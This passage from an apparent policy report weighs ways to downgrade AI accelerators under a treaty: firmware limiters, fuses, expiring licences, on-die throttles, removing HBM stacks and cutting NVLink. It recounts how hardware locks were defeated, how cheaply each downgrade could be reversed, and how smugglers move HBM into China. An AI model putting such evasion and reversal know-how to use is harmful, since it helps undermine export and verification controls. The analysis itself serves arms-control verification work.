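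*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that, within weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia accidentally published a developer driver that lacked part of the limiter on cryptocurrency mining. Two German websites confirmed that the card mined at full speed with this driver. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. The card accepted them because Nvidia had signed them, and they had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

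Nvidia put a revised limiter on most of its other cards in the series, and miners broke that too. NiceHash, a mining software company, recovered 70 percent of full speed in August 2021. On 8 May 2022 it reached 100 percent on every limited card except two (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Those two had a third version of the limiter, and eleven days later NiceHash recovered 90 percent of their speed as well (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022). Any owner could download and run each unlock. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that the company kept its method secret, presumably so that Nvidia could not fix the weakness.

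Nvidia itself removed the limiter in October 2022, when it no longer had a reason to keep it because Ethereum had stopped using miners. Owners got their performance back through a routine driver update. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency and found that the new driver raised its speed from 75 million to more than 103 million attempts per second.

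The mining limiter had to recognise mining and slow only that, so miners could in principle defeat it by making mining look like something else. A treaty could avoid this weakness. Petrie thinks a licensing scheme would probably be simpler to build than the limiter, because it doesn't need to tell one kind of work from another. The same is true of a firmware cap that slows everything.

### Nvidia's cut-down mining cards

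Nvidia also sold cards made for cryptocurrency miners. The CMP 170HX, from 2021, uses the same die design as the A100, but buyers could use only 8 gigabytes of its memory, or 10 on some models. Hackaday's *hacking an nvidia cmp 170hx crypto gpu for em sim work* (2024) reports that fuses slowed the multiply-add instructions that most scientific and AI software depends on. It also reports that Nvidia left small components off the circuit board, which reduced the card's connection to the rest of the computer to a single slow lane. An owner could solder those components on.

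For years this made the card nearly useless for anything but mining. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a detailed test by an enthusiast called niconiconi, found that integer arithmetic, which mining needs, still ran at about 60 percent of an A100's speed. Programs that used the slowed instructions were impractical, but an owner who rewrote software to avoid them could get 6.25 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about as much as a low-end graphics card. So a limit on particular instructions can leave other ways to do the same calculations, though in this case they were much slower.

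In 2026 a software tool defeated the memory limit on Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining cards, restoring 64 gigabytes on many 8-gigabyte cards and up to 80 on some 10-gigabyte cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* put the price of a card at $250. *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок*, on the Russian site iXBT (MPAK, 2026), reported that prices had risen about tenfold by early August. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* found cards that had recently cost $100 to $200 listed for $1,200 to $2,000.

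On 10 November the hardware researcher Kate Land documented a hardware method that recovered up to 80 gigabytes of memory on the 8-gigabyte card, and other owners reproduced it. The method reportedly costs $8 (Leong, 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*). The software method is reversible and needs no soldering, but recovering the last 16 gigabytes and some additional processing cores requires permanently modifying each card (Popular AI, 2026, *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*). Some owners claimed that an unlocked card could beat an A100, but this claim rests on a single benchmark (Amir, 2026, *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*).

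Digital Citizen reports that the software tool also restored the card's full arithmetic speed. If so, the fuses that slowed the arithmetic probably didn't disconnect any circuits. They would have recorded a setting, and software that the owner could change controlled whether it took effect. Negotiators should therefore ask what reads a fuse, because a feature described as "fused off" may be only as secure as the firmware that reads the fuse.

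Results varied a lot between cards, and many were stable only with 32 to 40 gigabytes switched on. Nvidia had used lower-grade dies, and it may have disabled some of the memory for failing quality tests. H100s downgraded by a treaty body would have worked perfectly beforehand, so their owners could expect a higher success rate than the mining-card owners had.

The memory limit lasted five years, but that is weak evidence that the lock was good. Few people wanted the card until AI models made its hidden memory valuable, and people then broke the lock within months. A downgraded H100 would be valuable from the first day.

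### Intel's AVX-512 instructions

Intel's Alder Lake processors, released in November 2021, contained circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits of data at once. Intel had decided not to support AVX-512 on these chips and told reviewers that it would fuse off the circuits. Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) found in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* that it had not done so. Wilson recounts in *Intel To End AVX-512 Support On All Alder Lake CPUs* that motherboard makers began offering firmware that turned AVX-512 on without Intel's approval.

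Intel responded first with microcode, low-level code that changes how a processor carries out its instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs* described a planned update that would block the workarounds. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, linked the loss of AVX-512 to Intel's May 2022 update and noted that Intel's release notes did not mention the change. Processors load microcode from the motherboard or the operating system each time they start, so owners who avoided the update could keep AVX-512.

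Intel then turned to fuses. In a March 2022 support page, *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, Intel acknowledged that it had not fused off AVX-512 in certain early desktop chips and said it planned to do so in future production. Nobody seems to have publicly revived AVX-512 on a fused Alder Lake chip. That is a better record than the mining limiter's, although few people had much to gain by trying.

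Intel used fuses only on chips it had not yet shipped. For processors already in customers' computers, it relied on microcode, even though it had designed the chips and held all the keys. A treaty body that wanted to downgrade existing accelerators would also be dealing with chips already in use, but with less knowledge and fewer tools than Intel had.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing, proposed by Petrie in 2024, would make a chip stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed its permission. Each licence is a small signed file that contains one chip's ID, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, its firmware checks for a valid licence that it hasn't used, records the serial number and begins counting down. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies another licence. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which an H100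 running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week.

Petrie estimated that a developer could build a basic version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and could put it on existing chips within a year if the chips had Secure Boot, rollback protection and secure memory. Secure memory is a tight constraint because a chip must record used licences where its owner cannot erase the record. The natural place is in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. At one fuse per licence, 100 spare fuses would last just under two years of weekly licences. Regulators could instead issue larger allowances, or each chip could request fresh permission whenever it starts.

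The regulator holds the key that signs licences. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from every regulator in a group, or from a fraction such as two thirds, which would suit a treaty. But the manufacturer still holds the firmware key and could release a version that never checks for a licence, so a licence is no harder to remove than an ordinary firmware limit. Its advantage is that it expires. If a government left the treaty, the other members could stop signing, and that government's chips would stop when their remaining allowance ran out, unless it had found a way round the lock or stockpiled licences. Petrie would have regulators demand signed reports from the chips, showing that they had used their old licences, before issuing more.

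A licence can also weaken a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation design in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires, and compares it to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to switch on features in processors they already own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers limiting a single ability, such as memory transfers. Treaty members could set the unlicensed level at 15 percent, for example, to keep converted chips useful, and nobody could raise the limit without the others' agreement.

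The main doubt is whether existing security features can withstand this use. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designers have mostly worked to protect users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. They distinguish attackers who would be embarrassed to be caught from those who would not care. A government that has publicly left a treaty is in the second group, and it can take chips apart openly with a national laboratory's budget.

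### Throttles and off-switches in future chips

Chip designers could make future accelerators easier to weaken. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study from July, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 and cut its resources one at a time, down to one eighth of their normal level. They wanted to let an operator slow an AI system that might be misbehaving, but the results are also relevant to downgrades. They examined the arithmetic behind both phases of inference, prefill (when the model reads its prompt) and decode (when it writes). Several of the cuts affect the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory that the die's cores share.

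| Resource, at one eighth of normal | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay (eight times longer) | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |
| Clock of the main memory | 60% | 68% |
| Clock of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% |

If a chip lost 80 percent of its speed, its owner would need about five of them to match one normal chip. Shrinking the cache slows prefill severely but hardly affects decode. Since training resembles prefill, a smaller cache might hamper training and leave chatbots usable, although the study did not simulate training. Longer cache delays slow decode severely but hardly affect prefill, and they lose their effect when the chip processes many requests together. To slow every use, a treaty would need to combine cuts or lower a clock speed.

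Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The cache cuts slowed these far less than they slowed language models, whereas switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. They argue that better software could recover little of the lost speed, because the code they tested already adapts to the hardware. They did not test how much a team could recover by redesigning a model around the weakness, as DeepSeek did with the H800's slower links.

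Each throttle would add at most about 10,700 one-bit storage circuits to the die, a negligible number. But manufacturers would have to design the throttles into new chips, because no update can add circuits to an A100 or H100. The throttles can also return to full speed within one clock cycle, so a lasting downgrade would need a fuse to fix the setting. On existing chips, the nearest equivalent is a firmware cap on clock speed, since accelerators normally have circuits for changing their clocks. The cap would also slow non-AI work, and it would last only as long as the firmware lock held.

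In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie also proposes building the licence check into the silicon. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it when the licence ran out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. To unlock the chips, an attacker would have to disable blocks all over the die of each one.

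Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in security hardware would replace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work on them. A treaty that took effect sooner would therefore have to rely on locks that existing chips can support.

### Locks that take a laboratory to undo

A chip that has left the factory may still have fuses that firmware can set. For example, the version counter behind rollback protection has to be changeable after sale. But setting a fuse has no effect unless a circuit or firmware responds to it, and manufacturers publish little about these features. Nvidia would have to tell a treaty body which fuses, if any, can still switch off arithmetic units or memory on an H100, and would probably have to supply the signed software that sets them.

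Cutting a connection inside the die avoids this dependence on keys. Laboratories can do it with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material at very small scales. Whoever converts the chip must first reach the die inside its package and find the right wire, which is hard without the manufacturer's design files. Restoring the chip involves similar work. O'Gara and colleagues note that these tools are getting cheaper, but that denser chips with more metal layers make a given feature harder to find. Cutting wires this way on a million chips would take an enormous amount of laboratory time, so the method is more plausible for small numbers of chips than as the standard way to convert them.

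The time it takes to restore each chip matters more than the difficulty of restoring the first one. NiceHash had to defeat Nvidia's limiter only once, and then every owner could download the result. If a government wanted to restore 10,000 downgraded chips and each took two days on a specialised machine, 50 machines would need 400 days, even if no chip were ruined. If a technician could restore a chip in an hour with cheap parts, 200 technicians working eight-hour days would finish in about a week. If a software change were enough, the chips would be restored as soon as someone restarted the servers.

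The mining cards show that requiring physical work on each chip is not enough by itself to prevent people from restoring disabled features. Unlocking the cards' last 16 gigabytes required a hardware modification to every card, but the parts cost only $8. To withstand a government's attempts to reverse it, a fuse has to switch off the circuit directly, and no firmware, signed or unsigned, should be able to override it. Outsiders can rarely confirm from published documents that a fuse works this way.

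Petrie recommended that independent researchers try to break any licensing firmware before governments rely on it. Treaty members could test a downgrade the same way, by giving a skilled team several hundred converted chips, the manufacturer's documents and a few months. The share of chips the team restored would give negotiators a first estimate of the share a cheating owner could recover.

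## Removing high-bandwidth memory

Removing a part leaves nothing to unlock, whereas locked circuits remain on the chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most important part to remove, because an accelerator can do almost nothing without it. HBM is also scarce, and Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, control 97 percent of production.

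### How a stack is attached

A stack is a small tower of memory dies with vertical wires running through it. A logic die at the bottom passes data between the memory and the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a recent stack that Micron made for an Nvidia accelerator, with 12 memory dies and a capacity of 36 gigabytes.

The stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Each stack on an H100 has 1,024 data lines, so thousands of connections must fit under a die about a centimetre across. These connections are microbumps, metal pillars tipped with solder and spaced roughly a twentieth of a millimetre apart. The assembler melts the solder to join the stack to the interposer, then lets a liquid resin called underfill flow between the bumps and harden. The resin holds the joints rigid so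 that repeated heating and cooling do not crack them. Larger solder bumps join the interposer to the base of the package, and even larger ones join the package to the circuit board.

An ordinary memory chip, such as one on a gaming card, has fewer than 200 solder balls, spaced about three quarters of a millimetre apart. Board-level repair shops routinely replace these chips. *AN-1448*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices to replacing packages with solder balls, describes measuring temperatures across the board, removing the part, cleaning leftover solder from the pads with an iron and fitting a new part.

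A soldering iron is far too coarse for microbumps, and the underfill still holds the stack in place after the solder has melted. SMT007 Magazine, a trade journal for circuit-board assembly, lists problems with removing underfilled parts from ordinary boards. Hot air can soften the resin under neighbouring parts, which then slide off their pads. Infrared heaters can overheat one spot, and chemicals often fail on resins not designed to be removable. These problems are probably worse inside an accelerator package, where the joints are much smaller and the neighbouring parts are the processor and the other stacks.

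How much the damage matters depends on which parts must still work afterwards. TechInsights extracted its Micron stack from an accelerator to slice it up and photograph it, so neither part had to work. A smuggler needs only the memory to work, while a treaty body that downgrades a chip needs only the processor to work. A government that wants to undo the downgrade needs both parts to work and a good joint between them.

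### Taking off all the stacks, or some, or none

With all five HBM stacks removed, an H100 cannot run a useful model. Its largest remaining memory is 50 megabytes of shared cache, so even a small 16-gigabyte model would need 320 chips just to hold its weights. The chip probably would not start, since its firmware and drivers are written to use HBM. If someone rewrote them to read the model from the server's memory, the connection would carry about 64 gigabytes per second, a fiftieth of what the HBM supplied.

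Removing the memory serves both sides poorly. The owner loses all use of the chip, while other governments still have to worry about a first-rate die that lacks only memory. The owner would lose little more by crushing the whole package, which would leave nothing to restore.

Removing only some of the stacks would leave the chip useful if it still ran, but it may well not. Nvidia uses the same processor design with five stacks in the H100 and six in the H20, so the design allows for empty memory positions. But Nvidia sets the number at the factory and configures each chip to match. An H100 that later lost three stacks would still be configured for five, and Nvidia would probably have to sign new firmware before the chip worked with two.

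The heat may also damage the processor or the remaining stacks. If each removal had a 10 percent chance of ruining the chip, removing three stacks would ruin about 27 percent of chips (1 − 0.9³). The true rate could be much lower or much higher. A treaty body would need to test the process on a few hundred chips before promising owners that their equipment would survive.

A chip that did survive would probably lose shared cache as well as high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia specifies 60 megabytes of cache for the H100's processor design with six memory stacks and 50 megabytes with five. An H100 with two stacks might therefore keep only 20 megabytes. Ma and Forzani's simulations suggest that the smaller cache would mostly slow the reading of prompts.

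A converter could instead disable some memory stacks and leave them in place. Nearly every chip should survive this if the converter uses firmware or fuses, because that doesn't require heating or moving any parts. But owners of Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card eventually recovered its disabled memory, so the method may be reversible.

Ruining a stack electrically and leaving it on the package might be harder to undo than removing it, because the owner would have to take off the ruined stack before fitting a working one. It is unclear whether a converter could ruin a stack without damaging the processor beside it, or whether the chip would then start. Data centres generally replace an H100 whose memory fails badly rather than run it on the remaining stacks. Inspection would also be harder, because an X-ray can show that a stack is missing, but a ruined stack may look the same as a working one.

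### What fewer stacks do to speed

Because a chip has to read all of a conventional model's weights for every token, its memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Each of the H100's five stacks supplies 16 gigabytes of memory and 670 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to generate each token. For one user of this model, an H100 with all five stacks can therefore generate at most 3,350 ÷ 16 = 209 tokens per second, and an H100 with two stacks at most 1,340 ÷ 16 = 84.

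| Stacks left | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second for one user | Memory left for conversations (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 3,350 | 209 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,680 | 168 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 | 2,010 | 126 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,340 | 84 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 | 670 | 42 | 0 |

Real speeds are lower because the chip also reads the conversation's key-value cache. But 84 tokens per second is many times faster than people read, so a single user would hardly notice the downgrade.

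The company running the service would notice the downgrade. Suppose the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, each conversation needs one gigabyte of cache, and the operator fills the remaining memory with conversations. In each round the chip reads the weights once, reads every conversation's cache and writes one token for every user. A full H100 reads 80 gigabytes per round and a two-stack H100 reads 32. Both take about 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second on either chip. But the full chip serves 64 users and the downgraded chip serves 16, so removing three fifths of the memory cuts total output by three quarters.

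Owners can recover some of the lost speed. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers halves the model to 8 gigabytes and raises the two-stack limit to 168 tokens per second, usually with little loss of quality. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so each reading of the large model's weights yields more than one token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 read only a fraction of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion weights would need nine unmodified H100s, or 21 with only two stacks.

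Owners can also combine chips. The 70-billion-weight model that takes up 140 gigabytes fits on two full H100s, or on five with two stacks each. Both groups have 160 gigabytes of memory and 6,700 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, so both have the same upper limit of 48 tokens per second. For this job, removing three stacks from each chip has the same effect as removing three in every five chips, provided that fast links connect the chips with fewer stacks. With slow links, those chips would perform considerably worse.

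Memory removal is a poor fit for a treaty that bans training but permits existing services. An H100 with two stacks keeps its full arithmetic speed, so it probably loses more of its ability to generate answers than to train. Training would still be harder, because 32 gigabytes has to hold the weights, the corrections to them and intermediate results, and developers would have to spread a large model over more chips. The method makes more sense if negotiators also want to limit how much AI each country can run.

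### The trade in recovered memory

Documented attempts to take HBM off a package and reuse it come from smuggling into China, which US export rules unintentionally encouraged. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first US controls on selling HBM to China, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. They apply to HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The type of stack used in the H100 can reach about 7. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries ship stacks below 3.3 if they meet certain conditions.

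The exemption that covered the H20's memory applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", as quoted in TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. When it applies, officials judge the package by its processing speed. The controls still cover a stack permanently attached to a die that serves only as its control interface, a workaround officials had foreseen. A slow but genuine processor was harder to exclude, although it is hard to argue that processing is the main function of a package that people buy for its memory.

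SemiAnalysis first reported on 16 April 2025 that companies were exploiting this. According to its report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics supplied stacks to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company. SPIL, a packaging company, put them beside a cheap logic die, and Faraday shipped the result to China, where buyers could unsolder the memory. Patel and colleagues inferred that the packages used very weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. They cited a surge in CoAsia's revenue as evidence of the trade.

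In a reply reported by TechRadar, Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover an HBM unit by unsoldering it. Wang had an interest in saying so, but both sides could be roughly right about different packages. Recovery may be close to hopeless from a normal package with hardened underfill and fairly easy from one designed to be taken apart.

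Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* went further and said that Huawei had fitted the recovered stacks to its Ascend 910C chips. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had taken several 910Cs apart and found Samsung and SK Hynix parts inside. This only weakly supports the refitting claim, because Huawei also had a large stock of memory that had never been in another package. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks in all. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance.

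By September 2025 the same analysts believed the Faraday route had closed, because revenues had returned to normal, but they warned that other routes might exist. In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described one, which Stan (2026) summarises in *HBM smuggling*. A smuggler runs a chip-design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them and ship the packages to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers carry them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops on the mainland, which TechRadar places in Shenzhen, heat the packages, lift off the memory and discard the processors.

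One unnamed Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, the generation after the H100's, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. TechRadar, citing Seoul Economic Daily, reports that failure rates are high but criticizes the account for giving no failure figures, shipment volumes or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules.

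A workshop that paid $500 per stack, roughly the old price, and sold the survivors for $4,000 would cover its purchases even if it ruined seven stacks in eight. The existence of a trade is therefore weak evidence that anyone can recover memory reliably. If The Information's sources are truthful, though, it is evidence against Wang's word "impossible".

### What happens to the removed stacks

A conversion programme would create a far larger supply of loose memory than smugglers could. Removing three stacks from each of 900,000 H100s would yield 2.7 million stacks. Huawei's 910C uses eight, so that is enough for 337,500 new accelerators, or about 169,000 if half the stacks were ruined. Grunewald and Akula describe the 910C's memory bandwidth as comparable to the H100's. A treaty that didn't control the removed stacks could therefore supply the scarcest part for new accelerators while weakening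 existing ones.

The temptation would be considerable for China. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, the country's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Grunewald and Akula expected more, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, but called their estimate highly uncertain. The lower forecast looks closer, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

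Inspectors should therefore watch the stacks being removed, check that their number matches the number of converted chips, and either see them crushed or put them into their own guarded store. Storage is riskier because the stacks are so small that ten thousand of them, without packaging, take up less than a litre. Destruction is costly because HBM is half the chip's production cost, so destroying three stacks in five would waste about 30 percent of that cost. Negotiators could also extend the MIRI draft's ban on unauthorised salvage to converted chips.

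Salvaged memory is not enough to restore a downgraded H100. The workshops in The Information's account throw the processors away. Huawei can package the recovered stacks with new processors, which is ordinary factory work once the stacks are clean. Refitting an old package is harder. Someone has to clear solder and hardened resin from the old interposer without breaking its wiring, align each new stack to within a fraction of a bump, and heat the package again without disturbing the processor or the remaining stacks. The firmware then has to accept the new stacks. Grunewald and Akula assume that only 7 in 10 new Chinese chips work after packaging, and a refit with used parts would probably do worse.

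A government with a packaging industry might prefer to remove the processor and mount it on a new interposer with new memory. That would avoid the dirty pads, but the processor would have to survive removal, and the owner would need a packaging line and five memory stacks per chip instead of three.

If the removed stacks are gone, either method needs memory from another source. Refitting 10,000 H100s with three stacks each takes 30,000 stacks, or $120 million at the Shenzhen price, which any government could afford. Getting that many stacks in secret would be harder, though how hard depends on the country. The United States has Micron, whereas China would have to rely on smugglers, old stockpiles or a domestic industry that is only starting up. The same conversion would therefore give Washington much more warning of Chinese cheating than it would give Beijing of American cheating. Chinese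 negotiators could reasonably ask for inspectors at the memory makers' factories in return.

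## Disabling chip-to-chip links in servers and racks

Cutting the links between chips limits how many chips can work on one task. Unlike removing memory, it leaves each chip's arithmetic and memory intact. Most of the parts that carry these links sit outside the chip package, so technicians can remove and reinstall them with ordinary service tools.

### The two networks

Chips in an AI cluster exchange data over two networks. The faster one joins a small group of chips inside one server or rack, and in Nvidia's machines it consists of NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips. The slower one joins these groups through network cards, switches and mostly optical cables. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes NVLink inside each rack and InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, between racks.

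Nvidia has doubled the speed of NVLink in each of its last two chip generations. The speeds below count traffic in both directions.

| Chip generation | NVLink speed per chip (GB/s) | Links per chip | Largest usual NVLink group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 12 | 8 chips, or 16 on two joined boards |
| H100 | 900 | 18 | 8 chips |
| Blackwell | 1,800 | 18 | 72 chips |
| Rubin | 3,600 | 36 | 72 chips |

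The network between racks is much slower than NVLink. In the GB300, the later of the two Blackwell racks, each tray of four chips can send 3,200 gigabits per second to other racks, according to Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture*. That is 100 gigabytes per second for each chip, compared with 900 in each direction over NVLink. The earlier GB200 rack has half the network speed, so NVLink is 18 times as fast there. Nvidia advertises NVLink as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but it counts both directions for NVLink and only one for Ethernet.

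### Servers and racks

In an eight-chip server, the accelerators and the NVSwitch chips share one large circuit board, the baseboard. It has six switch chips for the A100, four for the H100 and two for the B200. The links run through the board, so there is no cable to unplug.

A 72-chip rack is more modular. It has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each and nine switch trays with two switch chips each. According to Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, each accelerator has 18 links, one to each switch chip. The links run through four cable cartridges, tall units at the back of the rack that together hold more than 5,000 copper cables. The connectors align when a technician slides a tray in. Nvidia added more than 45 kilograms of steel to the rack because pressing so many connectors together takes about 2.7 tonnes of force (Nvidia, 2024).

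Google's TPU accelerators link directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Blocks of 64 chips use mainly copper cables, and optical switches join the blocks into groups of thousands. There are no switch trays inside a block, so disabling the links there would mean unplugging cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, using thousands of plug-in optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light. These are easy to pull out, but anyone with replacements can restore the links.

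### Where to cut a rack's links

The table compares six ways to disable the chip-to-chip links in a 72-chip Blackwell rack. The times are rough estimates that assume one technician, two hours of handling per tray, and parts already on hand.

| Cut | Work to make it | What stops | What keeps running | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software partitions | A few commands | NVLink between partitions | NVLink inside each partition; the network between racks | No parts; minutes |
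| Switch trays | Removing nine trays | NVLink throughout the rack | Each chip; slower exchanges within a tray; the network between racks | Nine trays; about two working days |
| Cable cartridges | Removing all 27 trays, then four cartridges | NVLink throughout the rack | The same as without switch trays | Four cartridges; about seven working days |
| Network cards and optical cables | Removing 72 cards and their cables | Fast traffic between racks | NVLink throughout the rack | Ordinary cards and cables; about five working days |
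| Connectors on compute trays | Damaging the connectors on 18 trays | NVLink throughout the rack | The same as without switch trays | New connectors or boards; time depends on repair shops |
| Links on the die | Installing signed firmware or setting fuses, with Nvidia's help | NVLink for each altered chip | The same as without switch trays | Nvidia's signing key, or nothing if a fuse switches the circuit off directly |

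Software partitions offer almost no protection against cheating, because the administrator who creates them can delete them with another command. Nvidia's guide to the GB200 rack (2025) explains how an administrator can split the 72 chips into separate groups, as small as one chip, that cannot reach each other's memory over NVLink. Cloud companies use partitions to keep customers' work separate, and they can trust the administrator. Under a treaty, the administrator works for the government that might cheat.

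Removing switch trays takes more work. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* calls for a trained technician, a lifting machine, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder and equipment for draining the coolant. Current racks lose all NVLink traffic if a single switch tray fails, according to Nvidia's partition guide, although administrators can still run jobs on individual chips. But removing only one tray may not disable the links permanently. Each chip would still have 16 of its 18 links connected to working switches, so the shutdown is probably a choice in Nvidia's software. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks to run with some trays missing, and it might be able to change the software for older racks too. Removing all nine trays from a rack avoids this risk.

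The cartridges take longest to reach. A technician must pull out every compute and switch tray, disconnect the power and loosen 54 screws on a support bracket, according to Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack*. The compute trays can then go back in, because their power and coolant come through separate connections. Lenovo notes that some customers' racks come without cartridges, which suggests the trays work without them.

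The extra labour would only briefly delay a government that wanted to reverse the cut. Restoring 10,000 chips means refitting 139 racks. At two hours per tray, 50 technicians would need about six working days to put back the switch trays, or about 19 to refit the cartridges. More technicians would shorten either time.

According to Nvidia's *Appendix B*, each rack has 72 network cards, one per accelerator. Replacing such cards is routine maintenance, and unplugging the optical cables is even faster. But each GB300 tray also has a separate card that links it to storage and users, with two 400-gigabit-per-second ports according to Lenovo's parts list. Removing only the cards for traffic between accelerators might leave a tray with up to a fifth of its outside bandwidth.

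Damaging the connectors on the compute trays would prevent the owner from restoring the links with spare switch trays and cartridges, because the fault would be on the boards that hold the accelerators. The connectors are dense and probably easy to ruin. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, estimated that Nvidia's later Kyber rack will have more than 87,000 NVLink pins and worried that some would bend. A damaged tray might harm a working cartridge if someone reinserted the tray, so a converter would want to remove the cartridges too. To repair the trays, the owner would need new connectors or boards, and people able to fit them.

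Disabling the links on the die is the only one of these methods that works even if the owner has every spare part. Nvidia already sells chips with some links inactive. Dell's *NVLInk Inactive and DCGMI Failure on NVIDIA H100NVL with Bridge* explains that one version of the H100 uses 12 of the die's 18 links and keeps six on standby in case others fail. The chip therefore works with inactive links, but standby links can still be activated, and a treaty would need them disabled permanently. As with other features on the die, a converter would need Nvidia's help to do this, and how hard it would be to reverse would depend on whether a fuse or firmware enforced it.

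Some chips may need a settings change before they can work alone. Customers who rent a single-H100 machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean must turn off NVLink before they can use CUDA, Nvidia's main programming software, according to the company's *How to Enable or Disable NVLink*.

### Cutting an eight-chip server

The switch chips in an eight-accelerator server are soldered to the board, so a technician cannot slide them out. Dell's service instructions for an A100 server describe how to unscrew and lift off the six heatsinks that cover the switch chips. The technician would then have to unsolder or destroy the chips without damaging the rest of the board, which powers the accelerators and connects them to the server.

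To reverse this, the owner would have to solder on new switch chips or move the accelerators to a new baseboard. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* calls for two people and a lifting device that can support 181 kilograms. But one new baseboard restores NVLink for eight chips, and nine new switch trays restore it for a 72-chip rack. A treaty body would have to track about 125,000 baseboards for a million chips in eight-chip servers, and the same number of switch trays for a million chips in racks.

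The accelerators in some servers are plug-in cards joined by small NVLink bridges. Dell tells technicians to hold a bridge by its edges and pull it off. Refitting it is just as easy, so whoever downgrades the servers would have to collect or destroy the bridges.

### What each cut does to training and inference

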